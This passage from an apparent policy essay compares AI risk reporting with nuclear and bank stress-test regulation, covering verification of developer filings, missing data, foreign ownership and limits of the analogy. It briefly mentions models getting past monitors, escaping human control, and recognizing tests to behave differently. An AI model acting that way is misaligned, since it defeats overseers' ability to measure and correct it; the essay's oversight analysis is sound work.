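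Checking the form would be harder. The NRC has inspectors at the plants and the Fed can examine a bank's books, but no AI institute has staff who can enter a developer's offices and compare the form with the company's records. Without such checks, a signature would deter lies but wouldn't prevent mistakes, such as Anthropic's failure to notice a set of records that contained a fourth security incident.

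The Fed's treatment of missing data may be the easiest rule to borrow, because it needs no legal power. If a developer won't say how much of its internal activity it monitors, an institute could assume a low figure, publish the resulting risk estimate and explain why the estimate is high. The developer would then have a reason to supply the real number. If the institute instead left out every question it lacked data on, developers would have a reason to withhold data.

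Foreign ownership need not stop a regulator from collecting data. Eight of the 32 banks that the Federal Reserve (2026) tested are American subsidiaries of foreign banks, including Barclays, HSBC and UBS, and they have to file like the others. Britain could make reporting a condition of selling AI models there. But a developer's London office may not hold the records of what its agents do in San Francisco, whereas a foreign bank's American subsidiary holds its own loans.

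### Where the comparison fails

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, but the chance of a catastrophe can sometimes be estimated without past examples. American engineers did this for nuclear reactors when there had been almost no reactor catastrophes. They estimated the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, and published their large study in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

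Even today, experience can't confirm the final figure. If each of about 95 American reactors had a 1 in 50,000 chance of core damage per year, the country would have such an accident only about once in 500 years. But operators test their generators regularly, so analysts can check the figure of 1 in 20 within a few years. Banks likewise have long records of how many borrowers default when unemployment rises.

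Far fewer parts of an AI risk estimate can be measured than parts of a reactor estimate. An institute can count how often a model gets past a monitor or completes a stage of an attack. It has almost no record of how often a terrorist group with a working recipe succeeds in making a weapon, or of what an AI system does once it has escaped human control. Those figures have to come from expert judgement, so the result will be much less certain than a reactor estimate, even if the arithmetic is the same.

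AI models also change too fast. A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, so the NRC can correct its model of the plant gradually. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. If AISI copied the Fed's two-year average, it would average Mythos 5.2's results with those of a model that predates Mythos Preview. A freeze like the Fed's on new results would leave ministers with figures for models that hardly anyone still used.

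The nuclear method depends on equipment failing about as often in tests as in use. That is reasonable for a generator, which doesn't start more reliably because an inspector is watching. A bank may rearrange its assets before a test, but it can't easily hide millions of individual loans. AI models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so it is doubtful that their failure rates in tests match those in use. Records of what models do in ordinary work would help more with this problem than extra tests, which is another reason to make developers report them.

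Finally, even complete and accurate reports from developers would cover only part of the calculation. Most of what can go wrong with a bank's loans or a reactor's pumps is inside the company that files the report. AI misuse depends on criminals and hostile states, which don't report to regulators, and on how well their targets defend themselves. Developers' reports could supply most of the available evidence about a model escaping control inside the company, but the government would have to find much of the evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons elsewhere.
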